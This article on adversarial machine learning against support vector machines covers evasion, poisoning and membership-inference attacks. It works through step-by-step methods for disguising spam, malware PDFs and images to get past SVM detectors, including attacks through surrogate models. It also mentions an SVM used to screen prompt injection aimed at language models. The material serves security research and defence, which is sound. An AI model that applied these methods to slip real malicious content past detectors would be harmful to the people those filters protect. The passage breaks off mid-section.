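# Evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on support vector machines, and defences against them

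## What is a support vector machine, and how can it be attacked?

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email. It places the boundary between the classes so that the gap on either side is as wide as possible. The first versions worked only where a boundary could separate the classes without error. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) gave the method its usual form by allowing some training examples to fall on the wrong side of the gap. SVMs became a standard tool for detecting spam, malicious software (malware) and network intrusions. In each of these uses, someone benefits when the classifier makes a mistake. The field of adversarial machine learning studies how such people attack learned classifiers and how to stop them, and SVMs were among its early targets.

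### The boundary and the margin

An SVM works on numbers, so a designer first turns each email into a list of features. Suppose there are only two: x₁ counts sales words such as "cheap", and x₂ counts office words such as "meeting". Every email is then a point on a plane, and a linear SVM gives it the score

g(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each feature counts, and b shifts every score up or down. The SVM classifies a sample as malicious if its score is positive and legitimate if it is negative, so the boundary is the straight line where g(x) = 0. With more features, the line becomes a hyperplane, its equivalent in higher dimensions, but the formula keeps the same form.

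Training chooses w and b. Write y = +1 for spam and y = −1 for legitimate email. A correct sign is not quite enough: the training problem asks for y·g(x) to reach at least 1. The lines g(x) = 1 and g(x) = −1 run parallel to the boundary, each at a distance of 1/‖w‖ from it, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The strip between them is the margin, so small weights mean a wide margin. Real data rarely leave the strip empty, and the SVM charges each offending point a penalty, the hinge loss:

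max(0, 1 − y·g(x))

The loss is zero for points safely on the right side and grows steadily the further a point strays. Putting the two aims together gives what textbooks call the primal problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·g(xᵢ))

The first term widens the margin and the second penalises violations of it. C sets the balance between them. A large C penalises training errors heavily and tends to produce a narrow margin that follows the data closely. When C is small, the penalty on the weights dominates, which is what regularisation means here. Many papers replace the hinge loss with "slack variables" ξᵢ, one per training point, but at the solution each ξᵢ equals that point's hinge loss, so the problem is the same.

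For example, training on the six emails below with C = 1 gives w = (0.5, −0.5) and b = 0.

| Email | Label | Sales words x₁ | Office words x₂ | Score g(x) | Hinge loss | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spam | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | spam | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | spam | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | legitimate | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | legitimate | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 6 | legitimate | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

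Each sales word adds half a point and each office word subtracts half a point. The margin extends 1.41 units on each side of the boundary, and emails 3 and 4 are on the wrong side. Lowering C to 0.3 shrinks the weights to (0.3, −0.3) and widens the margin to 2.36 units on each side, so emails 2 and 5 also fall inside it.

### Which training points count

The last column of the table comes from a second way of writing the same problem, the dual. Here every training point gets one number, αᵢ, and training picks the values that

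minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ, subject to Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0 and 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C

For a linear SVM, k(xᵢ, xⱼ) is just the product xᵢ·xⱼ. The score then becomes a weighted comparison of the new input with the training points:

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

In the linear case, the weights are w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, which here gives 0.75·(3, 1) + 1·(1, 2) − 1·(2, 1) − 0.75·(1, 3) = (0.5, −0.5).

The value of α sorts the training points into three kinds. Points with α = 0, like emails 1 and 6, lie beyond the margin on the correct side, and the designer could delete them and retrain without moving the boundary. Points with α between 0 and C lie exactly on the edge of the margin. Points with α = C violate the margin, and some of them, like emails 3 and 4, are misclassified. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, call points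 with α = C "error vectors" and use "support vector" only for points on the edge. The more common usage counts every point with α above zero as a support vector.

So a few training points can determine the whole boundary, and these are the points near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. Capping each point's multiplier αᵢ at C limits its influence somewhat, but in a linear SVM the point contributes αᵢyᵢxᵢ to the weights, which still grows with the size of xᵢ.

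The dual form uses the training data only through k, the kernel, and this opens the way to curved boundaries. A kernel is a similarity function that equals an ordinary product of two points after some mapping into a richer space. The designer never has to compute the mapping. The linear kernel is x·z. The Gaussian kernel, also called the radial basis function or RBF kernel, is

k(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²)

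It equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. With γ = 0.5, two points at distance 1 have a similarity of 0.61, and at distance 3 only about 0.01. The score of a Gaussian SVM is therefore higher near malicious support vectors and lower near legitimate ones. Far from all of them, the score approaches b, so the sign of b alone decides the class.

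In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) call any model whose score has this form a "kernel machine". The SVM is the kernel machine trained with the hinge loss.

### Why security work uses SVMs

Early detectors compared each file or message against signatures, which are fixed patterns from known attacks. Signatures are fast, but an attacker can evade them by altering a few characters. Biggio and colleagues recount that security engineers brought in learned classifiers because these generalise, so they can flag a variant that nobody has catalogued. The two approaches work well together because signatures quickly filter out most known attacks and leave the rest to the classifier. In network security, some systems use a one-class SVM, a variant that learns only what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at everything else. This causes false alarms,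 because much unusual traffic is harmless.

Neural networks have since replaced SVMs in much of machine learning, but SVMs are still used where speed and simplicity matter. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) uses a linear SVM as the first screen against prompt injection, which is text meant to override a language model's instructions. The screen runs on every request, so it has to be fast and easy to inspect. Corll also argues that it should not be a language model, because the text it checks could then manipulate it. The finished filter is a fixed table of weights for short strings of characters, and it scores each request with a single sum.

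Elsewhere the SVM serves mostly as a baseline. *LiteShield* (2026) includes one among six lightweight classifiers for detecting intrusions in networks of small connected devices. For Android malware, the usual baseline is DREBIN, a 2014 detector that extracts an app's permissions, API calls and network addresses without running the app and feeds them to a linear SVM. *DeepTrust* (2025) calls DREBIN the most popular framework for Android malware detection, and *DRMD* (2025) treats it as a "foundational benchmark". *Benchmarking Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Caragea and colleagues, 2025) also uses a linear SVM as one of its standard comparisons, but notes that training one on a large dataset takes a lot of memory and time.

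### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

A claim that a classifier is secure should specify the attacker. The most widely used framework for doing this in work on SVMs is in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017). The framework, which first appeared in 2014, describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and assumes that the attacker acts rationally given all three.

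An attacker may aim to violate integrity, availability or privacy. An integrity violation gets malicious inputs accepted as legitimate, an availability violation causes so many errors that the system becomes useless to its honest users, and a privacy violation extracts confidential information. Goals can also be more or less specific. The attacker may need to get one particular email through, or any spam at all. In the framework, the analyst expresses the goal as a quantity the attacker maximises, such as the share of malicious samples that the classifier misses.

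An attacker's knowledge has five components: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the learned parameters, and any feedback the system gives, such as the labels it returns for the attacker's own test inputs. It is seldom realistic to assume that the attacker knows the exact score function, but doing so shows the worst case. A more plausible attacker knows the features and that the target is an SVM, gathers similar data, and trains a surrogate model to practise on. Biggio and colleagues warn designers against relying on the features or the type of model staying secret. A defence that depends on a secret feature list may fail all at once when the list leaks.

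Capability covers whether the attacker can alter training data, test data or both, how many samples of each class they can alter, and which features they can change and by how much. Practical constraints also limit these changes. Malware, for example, must still work after its author disguises it, so adding code that never runs is easy, whereas removing functional code may break the program. Experimenters usually express capability as an attack budget, which is the maximum distance an input can be moved or the maximum share of the training set that can be changed. Once goal, knowledge and capability are fixed, finding the best attack is an optimisation problem, and much of the research on attacking SVMs consists of solving it.

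### Evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks

An evasion attack changes an input at test time without changing the classifier. Email 2 in the table has three sales words, one office word and a score of 1. Suppose the spammer writes "che4p" for "cheap" and garbles the other two sales words in the same way. A reader still understands the message, but the filter now counts no sales words, so the score drops to −0.5 and the email goes through.

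Poisoning happens earlier, during training. Detectors need regular retraining on fresh samples, some of which come from outside. Biggio and colleagues give the example of a detector for malicious PDF files. An attacker adds malware that shares features with ordinary documents to the training set, and after retraining the detector starts to block ordinary documents too. A label flip is a narrower form of poisoning in which the attacker changes only the labels of training points. Poisoning can spoil every decision the classifier makes until someone cleans the data and retrains it, whereas evasion causes one wrong decision at a time.

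A privacy attack extracts information about a model or its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), includes in this category reconstructing training data, stealing the model and membership inference, which means determining whether a given record was in the training set. Suppose a clinic trains a classifier on the records of patients with a certain illness and lets outsiders query it. An insurer who can establish that a particular person's record was in the training set learns something about that person's health. Kernel SVMs have a distinctive privacy weakness because their score formula contains the support vectors, which are training records.

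Older papers call attacks on training "causative" and attacks on a finished classifier "exploratory", so in their terms evasion is an exploratory integrity attack.

Most machine learning assumes stationarity, meaning that the training data and the data the classifier later meets are independent draws from the same source. SVM training relies on this assumption, and so does the usual practice of testing a classifier by counting its errors on held-out data. Evasion breaks the assumption on the test side and poisoning breaks it on the training side, so a classifier with an excellent test score may still be highly vulnerable to either. These attacks also differ from ordinary drift, in which data change over time. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed in *Adversarial Classification* that methods for handling drift let the data change but do not let the change depend on the classifier,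 as an attacker's changes do. Privacy attacks do not require anyone to tamper with the data. Membership inference works when a model responds differently to the records it was trained on than to new records from the same source.

### From spam filters to SVMs, 2004 to 2013

The first studies concerned simpler classifiers. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game in which the spammer is penalised for every change to a message and the filter, a simple probabilistic classifier called naive Bayes, anticipates the disguise with the smallest penalty. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, soon dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter perfectly and gave efficient methods for reverse-engineering linear classifiers. In 2006 Barreno and others asked whether machine learning could be secure at all, and sorted the possible attacks into a taxonomy that the later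 threat model builds on. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to the same year, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and attacks on spam filters to 2008. In 2012 Biggio and others poisoned SVMs, using gradients, the directions in which a quantity changes fastest, to compute damaging training points. Many researchers still hoped that curved boundaries would at least resist evasion. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, recall that in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attributed the surprising robustness of a PDF malware detector to its Gaussian kernel, although the attack it had withstood was suited to linear classifiers. An attack designed for nonlinear classifiers followed that same year, when Biggio and others evaded nonlinear SVMs by following the gradient of the score downhill. Shortly afterwards, similar findings about deep neural networks made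 the subject famous.

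## How does an attacker disguise an input from a known SVM?

An attacker who knows a trained SVM completely can compute the score g(x) of any input before submitting it. If the SVM is linear, a short formula gives the smallest change that moves a malicious input across the boundary. A kernel SVM has a curved boundary and no such formula, so the attacker has to search, usually by gradient descent on g(x).

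### The shortest way across a linear boundary

Let r be the change the attacker makes to the input x. A linear SVM gives the altered input the score

g(x + r) = g(x) + w·r

The attacker can reach the boundary with any change r that satisfies w·r = −g(x). Which of these changes is smallest depends on how one measures size. Euclidean distance measures the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs. Another measure counts only the feature that changes most, which suits an attacker who may alter every feature by the same small amount. A third adds up the sizes of the changes to all features, which suits a spammer who wants to alter as few words as possible.

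Hölder's inequality, a standard result about vectors, covers all three. It limits how far a change of a given size can move the score:

|w·r| ≤ ‖r‖ₚ · ‖w‖ₛ, where 1/p + 1/s = 1

Here p stands for the measure of change (2 for Euclidean distance, ∞ for the largest single change, 1 for the total), and ‖w‖ₛ is the matching "dual norm" of the weights. Since |w·r| has to equal |g(x)|, the smallest possible change has size

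|g(x)| / ‖w‖ₛ

and some move of exactly this size always reaches the boundary.

An SVM with w = (3, 4) and b = −8 gives the malicious input x = (3, 1) a score of 9 + 4 − 8 = 5.

| Measure of change | Dual norm of w | Smallest change | Move | New point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 5/5 = 1 | (−0.6, −0.8) | (2.4, 0.2) |
| Largest change to any feature | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | (−0.71, −0.71) | (2.29, 0.29) |
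| Total change | max(3, 4) = 4 | 5/4 = 1.25 | (0, −1.25) | (3, −0.25) |

All three new points score zero. The Euclidean move is perpendicular to the boundary, r = −g(x)·w/‖w‖². When every feature may move equally far, the attacker moves them all, each against the sign of its weight. To minimise the total change, the attacker changes only the second feature, because a unit there lowers the score by 4, while a unit of the first feature lowers it by only 3. Biggio and Roli recount that early attacks on linear spam filters worked this way, with spammers altering the words with the largest weights first.

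If the features are counts, the last move is impossible, since no email contains −0.25 words. The attacker can lower the second feature only to zero, which leaves a score of 1, and must remove the rest by lowering the first feature by 1/3. The total change rises to 1.33.

Biggio and Roli note that limiting the Euclidean distance or the largest single change in an image produces a faint blur over the whole picture, whereas limiting the total change produces a few strongly altered pixels. The blur can be very faint when there are many pixels. If 784 pixels all have weights of the same size c, each needs to change by only |g(x)|/(784c).

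The formula puts the input exactly on the boundary, so in practice the attacker makes a slightly larger change. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), an attack on neural networks that builds on the linear case, multiplies the change by 1.02. In the example, that takes the score from 5 to −0.1.

Su, Li and Cui (2022), in *Optimization Models and Interpretations for Three Types of Adversarial Perturbations*, applied the Euclidean formula to linear SVMs that classify images. Fooling an SVM that separated handwritten zeros from ones took an average change of 1.74, about 20 per cent of the average image length of 8.79. For photographs of dogs and trucks, the average change was 0.13, about 0.4 per cent of the average length of 30.45, and the altered photographs looked the same to a human eye. Su and colleagues connect this difference with the larger number of features in the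 photographs (3,072 against 784), but the comparison can't isolate that cause because telling dogs from trucks is also much harder for a linear classifier than telling zeros from ones.

The formula makes attacks fast to compute. On an ordinary laptop, training the digit classifier took 1.37 seconds and computing an attack took about half a millisecond. The formula also extends to classifiers with several classes, where each class has its own weight vector and a flat boundary separates the input's current class from each of the others. The attacker computes the distance to every boundary and moves the input across the nearest one.

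Su and colleagues also looked for a single change that works on many inputs. In a linear SVM, the best Euclidean direction is −w for every malicious input, so an attacker can prepare one change and add it to all of them. The same change pushes legitimate inputs further onto their own side, so it can't fool the SVM on both classes, and its success rate over all the data can't exceed the share of the larger class. On the digits, a change of length 3 fooled the SVM on 53.66 per cent of the test images, the share of ones among them.

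### Going further than the boundary

A defender can easily catch inputs that have only just crossed. Flagging everything with a score above −0.5, instead of above zero, would stop all three moves in the table, at the price of more false alarms. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, work they first presented in 2013, therefore assume an attacker who spends the whole budget on making the score as low as possible:

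minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here x⁰ is the original malicious input, d is the chosen distance and d_max is the attack budget. For a linear SVM with a Euclidean budget, the optimal attack moves x⁰ in the direction −w by the full distance d_max. With a budget of 2, this lowers the example input's score from 5 to −5.

Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that an attack should change its input as little as possible. Minimal changes are useful for measuring how sensitive a classifier is. For a security test, Biggio and Roli prefer to repeat the low-score attack with increasing budgets, because this shows how quickly the classifier's performance falls as the attacker gets stronger.

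### Following the score downhill

With a kernel SVM, the direction that lowers the score fastest differs from place to place. The attacker finds it by reversing the gradient. Since the score is a weighted sum of kernels, so is its gradient:

∇g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ ∇k(x, xᵢ)

For the Gaussian kernel,

∇k(x, xᵢ) = −2γ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ)

and for the polynomial kernel k(x, xᵢ) = (x·xᵢ + c)ᵖ, another common choice for curved boundaries,

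∇k(x, xᵢ) = p(x·xᵢ + c)ᵖ⁻¹ xᵢ

For the linear kernel, ∇k is xᵢ, so ∇g equals w everywhere. For the Gaussian kernel, descending g moves the input away from malicious support vectors and towards legitimate ones, and a support vector's influence fades quickly once it is far from the input.

The attack of Biggio and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Start at x⁰ and choose a step length t.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and scale it to length 1.
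3. Move a distance t in the opposite direction.
4. If the new point lies further than d_max from x⁰, project it back onto the edge of the permitted region. Enforce any other limits too, such as pixel values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a move lowers the score by less than a small tolerance ε.

Here is the linear example again, with t = 0.5 and a Euclidean budget of 1.2:

| Move | Point | Distance from x⁰ | Score |
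|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 1) | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | (2.7, 0.6) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | (2.4, 0.2) | 1 | 0 |
| 3, before projection | (2.1, −0.2) | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| 3, after projection | (2.28, 0.04) | 1.2 | −1 |

A fourth move would overshoot and return to the same point, so the search stops with a score of −1. The procedure is the same on a curved boundary, except that the direction changes at every move. Later attacks refine the step length. For example, AutoPGD, which Yadav and colleagues use to test kernel machines, adjusts the step length during the search.

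### Why descent stalls, and how mimicry helps

Each move uses only local information, so it can take the attacker in the wrong direction. Suppose a Gaussian SVM has a single feature, γ = 0.5 and b = 0, with a malicious support vector at 0 and a legitimate one at 2, both with α = 1. The boundary is halfway between them, at 1. An attacker who starts at 0.5 lowers the SVM's score by moving right, and so crosses the boundary.

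An input that starts at −2 has a score of 0.14. The nearby malicious support vector dominates the gradient there, so the attack moves the input left, away from that vector, to −3 and then to −4, where the score is 0.0003. The score keeps falling towards zero but never becomes negative. The input is now far from every training point, where the surface is almost flat, and the search stops with the SVM still classifying the input as malicious.

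Far from the training data, the score is close to b, so the sign of b determines how the SVM classifies an input there. Moving far enough from the malicious examples is sufficient if b is negative, but the attacker has to find the legitimate region if b is positive. When the attacker works from an estimate of the score, an input that appears to succeed far from the data may still fail against the real SVM, because training data do little to determine the score there.

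Biggio and colleagues deal with this by adding a second term to the quantity the attacker minimises:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate examples that the attacker has collected. It is a kernel density estimate, which is large where these examples are crowded and small where there are none. The bandwidth h sets how far each example's influence reaches, and λ sets the term's weight. It is called the mimicry term, after attacks that disguise malicious network packets as normal traffic. The five-step algorithm remains the same, with F in place of g.

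In the one-feature example, suppose the attacker knows only the legitimate example at 2, and take k = exp(−distance²/h), h = 10 and λ = 5. At −2 the score pushes the input left with a strength of 0.27, but the mimicry term pushes it right with a strength of 0.81, so the input now moves right. Its score first rises to about 0.9 as it passes the malicious support vector, then falls, and turns negative once the input is past 1.

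That route is 3 units long, so it is useful only to an attacker with a budget above 3. In general, mimicry takes a less direct path and needs more changes to reach the same score. In their 2014 chapter on SVM security, Biggio and colleagues add that it can make the search miss empty regions where the score really is negative, which is most harmful to the attack when the budget is small. The weight should be set so that λ/(nh) is comparable with the range of the scores, or the term has no noticeable effect.

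Mimicry addresses one cause of failure. Another is a very narrow Gaussian kernel. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (2017) illustrates how the downhill path can lead away from the boundary with such a kernel.

### Word counts and other whole numbers

Gradient descent produces fractional values, and a spammer can't write 2.4 sales words. For such features Biggio and colleagues restrict each move to neighbouring points that could exist, for example those with one word more or one word fewer. The attacker could compute F at every neighbour, but with thousands of words this takes many evaluations. A cheaper rule picks the neighbour z whose direction best matches the downhill gradient, by maximising

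−(z − x)·∇F(x) / ‖z − x‖

If each neighbour differs from x in one feature by one unit, the rule amounts to changing the feature with the steepest gradient among those that can still move in the right direction. A one-unit step can overshoot a low point on a curved surface, so the attacker skips any change that would raise F.

For x = (3, 1) and weights 3 and 4, an attacker following the rule first removes the only word of the second kind, which lowers the score to 1. That count can't go lower, so the attacker then removes a word of the first kind. This lowers the score to −2, so removing two words is enough to disguise the input.

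Sometimes the attacker can add content but not remove it. Both weights in this example are positive, so adding words would only raise the score. The spam filter from the six-email example is easier to get past, because each office word subtracts half a point. Email 2 has a score of 1, so two extra office words bring it to the boundary and a third gets it through. Biggio and colleagues used the same restriction when they attacked detectors of malicious PDF files.

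The search produces a list of feature values, but the attacker still has to create an email or file that has them. This is straightforward for word counts but much harder for features such as n-grams, which are short overlapping strings, because editing one string also changes its neighbours. Biggio and colleagues suggest altering the real object at every step of the search and keeping its features as close as possible to the values given by the gradient step.

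### A 3 that passes for a 7

Biggio and colleagues tried the attack on handwritten digits so that its effects could be seen. They trained a linear SVM with C = 1 on 100 randomly chosen images to tell 3s from 7s, with 3 as the "malicious" class. Each image has 784 pixels with grey levels from 0 to 255. The attacker knew the classifier fully and could change the grey levels by a total of 5,000, or 2.5 per cent of the largest possible change. Each step used 10 of that total, so the attack ran for 500 steps.

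Without mimicry (λ = 0), the score of a correctly classified 3 fell quickly, and the SVM reliably classified the final image as a 7 even though it looked only slightly like one. With mimicry (λ = 10), the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

An image doesn't need to look much like the legitimate class to get a low score. A linear SVM accepts everything on the far side of its boundary, including images unlike any 7 in its training data, so making the image less like a 3 was enough. Mimicry didn't help this attacker, and it arguably weakened the disguise, since a blend of two digits is no longer clearly a 3. The demonstration follows one image and gives no success rate. The PDF experiment did measure success rates, and there mimicry hindered attacks on a linear SVM but helped against a Gaussian one.

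### Smallest changes for curved boundaries

Gradient descent with a budget finds low scores, but it doesn't measure how close an input is to a curved boundary. *DeepFool* estimates this by treating the boundary as flat. At the current point it replaces the curved score with its tangent, applies the linear formula with the gradient in place of w,

r = −g(x)·∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖²

and repeats from the new point until the sign changes. In effect this is gradient descent with an automatic step length. In the one-feature example, the formula sends an attacker at 0.5 a distance of 0.60, although 0.5 would reach the boundary. From −2 it fails in the same way as plain descent. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that the method has no guarantee of finding the smallest change, though in their experiments on neural networks it found smaller ones than the rival attacks did.

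Montalbano and Banchi (2024), in *Quantum Adversarial Learning for Kernel Methods*, apply this step to SVMs whose kernel comes from a quantum computer. The circuit encodes each input as a quantum state, and the kernel measures how much two states overlap. They obtain the gradient by evaluating the kernel at slightly shifted inputs. Near the boundary, they switch to a fixed step length because the automatic one becomes tiny. The SVMs they attacked, which classified scans as hand or breast, were also vulnerable. They also expect deep quantum circuits to give many inputs scores close to zero, which would make attacks easier.

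Su and Li (2022), in *An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines*, replace the step-by-step search with a system of equations. For an input with a positive score, the smallest Euclidean change r that brings the score down to −ε has to satisfy

2r + μ∇g(x + r) = 0 and g(x + r) = −ε, with μ > 0

The first equation requires the change to point opposite to the gradient at the modified input, so that it meets the curve g = −ε at a right angle. The second puts the modified input just past the boundary. With d features, this gives d + 1 equations in d + 1 unknowns, which a standard numerical solver can handle.

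Su and Li prove that a suitable change always exists, because the attacker could turn the input into a correctly classified training example of the other class. They also prove that the smallest change satisfies the equations. But the problem is generally not convex, so other changes may satisfy them too, and a solver may return one of those instead.

In Su and Li's tests, with ε set to 10⁻⁵, the method changed the SVM's decision on every image, both for digits (with linear, Gaussian and polynomial kernels) and for 4,038 photographs of dogs and trucks (with a Gaussian kernel). The attacker could make the change as large as necessary, so this success rate is less impressive than it sounds. Su and Li say that their changes are smaller than those of other methods, but they compare them only with the formula for linear SVMs, which gives the same answer. The equations are a clearer improvement,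 because they describe what a smallest change must look like. Zheng and Li (2025), in *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study*, accordingly list both this method and the linear formula among work that helps to explain attacks.

A failed attack on a kernel SVM doesn't prove that the input is safe. *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (Liu, Gu and Qin, 2023) gives a way to prove safety against small changes. For an input that the SVM classifies as malicious, the method computes a lower bound on the score when no feature changes by more than δ. If the bound is positive, no attack within that limit can succeed.

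A simple bound of this kind is easy to work out for the one-feature SVM. If an input at 0.5 can move by at most 0.3, its similarity to the malicious support vector stays above 0.72 and its similarity to the legitimate one stays below 0.49. The score therefore stays above 0.23, so the SVM still classifies the input as malicious. With many features, such bounds become too pessimistic because they combine worst cases that can't all occur at the same point.

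Liu and colleagues tighten the bound. They rewrite the SVM as a small neural network, allow mismatches between its layers but penalise them, and adjust the penalties to raise the bound as far as possible. If the bound is still negative, the input may or may not be safe. On images of handwritten digits and clothing, their method certified as many inputs as an earlier verifier, SAVer, for linear kernels, and more for nonlinear ones.

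## Can an attacker evade an SVM without seeing it?

An attacker can usually evade an SVM without seeing its weights or support vectors. They can train a surrogate, a substitute classifier for the same task, and modify the malicious input until the surrogate misclassifies it. Inputs that fool one classifier often fool another, a property known as transferability. If the attacker can query the SVM, they can use its outputs to improve the surrogate or, if the SVM is linear, to work out its weights exactly.

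### Attacking a substitute

The attack has five steps:

1. Gather data similar to the target's training data. A spammer can collect emails from other sources, and a network intruder can record traffic.
2. Label the data. An attacker who can query the target uses its answers as labels. For example, a spammer can open an account with the email provider and see which messages reach the inbox. Without queries, the attacker uses the true labels.
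3. Train a surrogate, which gives each input an estimated score ĝ(x).
4. Run the gradient attack on ĝ instead of g.
5. Send the result to the target.

The target's predictions are better than true labels for training the surrogate, because the surrogate should copy the target's mistakes as well as its correct decisions. True labels work nearly as well if the target makes few mistakes.

Demontis (2018), in *Securing Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, distinguishes surrogate data from a surrogate learner. An attacker who knows that the target is an SVM but lacks its training data needs surrogate data. If the data are public but the algorithm is secret, the attacker needs a surrogate learner. A surrogate learner is also useful when the algorithm is known but hard to attack directly, such as a decision tree, which has no gradient to follow.

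### Malicious PDF files

Biggio and colleagues tested surrogate attacks on SVMs that detect malicious PDF files. A PDF file consists of linked objects, which can include program code, and keywords give the type of each object. The SVMs classified each file by how often each of about 100 keywords occurred. Removing an object tends to corrupt the file, but anyone can add objects by appending a new version of the document. The attacker could therefore only increase the counts, with a budget of 0 to 50 added keywords.

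The data were 500 malicious files from a collection named Contagio and 500 harmless files from the web. Biggio and colleagues split them at random into 500 files for training and 500 for testing, repeated this five times and averaged the results. They capped every count at 100 to limit the influence of unusual files. They set an SVM's threshold to give false alarms on 0.5 per cent of harmless files and measured the miss rate, the share of malicious files that the SVM accepts. Each test set had only about 250 harmless files, so this threshold allowed roughly one false alarm, which makes the miss rates imprecise.

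An attacker with full knowledge of a linear SVM almost always evaded it after adding 5 to 10 keywords, whatever the value of C. The attack repeatedly added the keyword that lowered the score most, usually /Linearized, and would have moved on to the next keyword only after reaching the cap of 100. SVMs with a Gaussian kernel were harder to evade, but their miss rates also rose as the attacker added more keywords.

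The attacker without full knowledge knew the features and the type of SVM, but not the trained model or its training data. This attacker had 100 other files, a fifth as many as the target had learned from, and labelled them by querying the target. The surrogate SVMs trained on these files used C = 100 to fit the labels closely. The attacks succeeded only slightly less often than those with full knowledge. Using the files' true labels instead gave similar results, because the targets classified almost every file correctly.

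The mimicry term draws the search towards known legitimate examples. It made attacks on linear SVMs less successful, whether or not the attacker had full knowledge. Against a Gaussian SVM with γ = 1, it significantly raised the success rate when the attacker had full knowledge. In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues report no significant improvement when the attacker used a surrogate, although one might expect mimicry to help more there, since a surrogate's scores are least reliable far from the data. They note that an attacker who can only add keywords may find it hard to imitate a legitimate file.

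The keywords that the attacks added most often also included /OpenAction, /Comment, /Root and /PageLayout. These occur mainly in legitimate files, and an attacker can add them by inserting comments, harmless actions or extra pages. Biggio and colleagues therefore question whether a detector can rely on a file's structure alone. However, the attacker in the experiment had the advantage of a surrogate whose files came from the same collection as the target's, and knew exactly which features to count.

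### Why the same disguise works on two classifiers

Suppose the target is a linear SVM with weights w and the surrogate is a linear SVM with weights ŵ. The attacker moves the input a distance d_max in the direction −ŵ, which lowers the target's score by

d_max · (w·ŵ)/‖ŵ‖ = d_max · ‖w‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. With full knowledge, θ is zero and the score falls by d_max·‖w‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the full effect that the surrogate attack keeps.

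Take the earlier target with w = (3, 4), an input with a score of 5 and a budget of 1.2. An attacker who knows w can lower the score by 6, to −1. A surrogate with weights (4, 3) reverses the importance of the two features, but its cosine with w is still 0.96, so the attack lowers the score by 5.76, to −0.76, and the input gets through. A surrogate that has learned only the first feature, with weights (1, 0), has a cosine of 0.6. The attack then lowers the score by 3.6, to 1.4, and the target still catches the input.

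Only the direction of ŵ matters, so the surrogate's scores can be on a different scale from the target's. An attacker who can change only a few features needs to know even less. The PDF attacker needed to know little more than which keyword lowered the score most.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives the same formula for any classifier with a gradient, replacing the weights with the gradients of the two classifiers. For curved boundaries the formula is an approximation that works best when the change is small or the surface is fairly smooth. It separates two influences on transfer. One is the alignment between the two classifiers' gradients, measured by the cosine. The other is the size of the target's gradient, which sets how much damage any attack can do. Strong regularisation usually makes this gradient smaller. Demontis and colleagues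 warn against using gradient size to compare different learning algorithms, and in their tests the classifier with the largest gradients was not the most vulnerable.

They add a third influence, the variability of the surrogate. If retraining a surrogate on a fresh sample changes its score surface a lot, some of the dips in that surface are due only to the particular sample. Gradient descent may end in one of these dips, which the target probably lacks. A heavily regularised surrogate has a smoother surface, so the search is more likely to follow slopes that the target shares.

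This also explains why an attacker should go well past the surrogate's boundary. The target's boundary is in a slightly different place, so an input that barely crosses the surrogate's may not cross the target's. For curved boundaries, Demontis and colleagues also run a second search in case the first stalls. It starts from a random example of the opposite class, which they first bring within the budget.

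Different types of classifier may align because they learn the same patterns from similar data. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, describes a proposal that the weakness comes from the dataset, which contains useful but fragile patterns that many algorithms learn. The survey also points out that attacks transfer more easily to detectors with two classes than to classifiers with many. An image altered to be assigned to a particular wrong class is rarely assigned to that class by a second classifier, but a malware author only needs the detector to choose "legitimate", the one alternative to "malicious".

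### SVMs as targets and as surrogates

Demontis and colleagues tested their account on images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained targets on 5,900 images and surrogates on either a separate 5,900 or a fifth of those. They used true labels, so the attacker made no queries. The classifiers included linear SVMs with C = 0.01 and C = 100, Gaussian SVMs with C = 1 and C = 100, neural networks, and random forests, which combine many decision trees. They repeated each test ten times.

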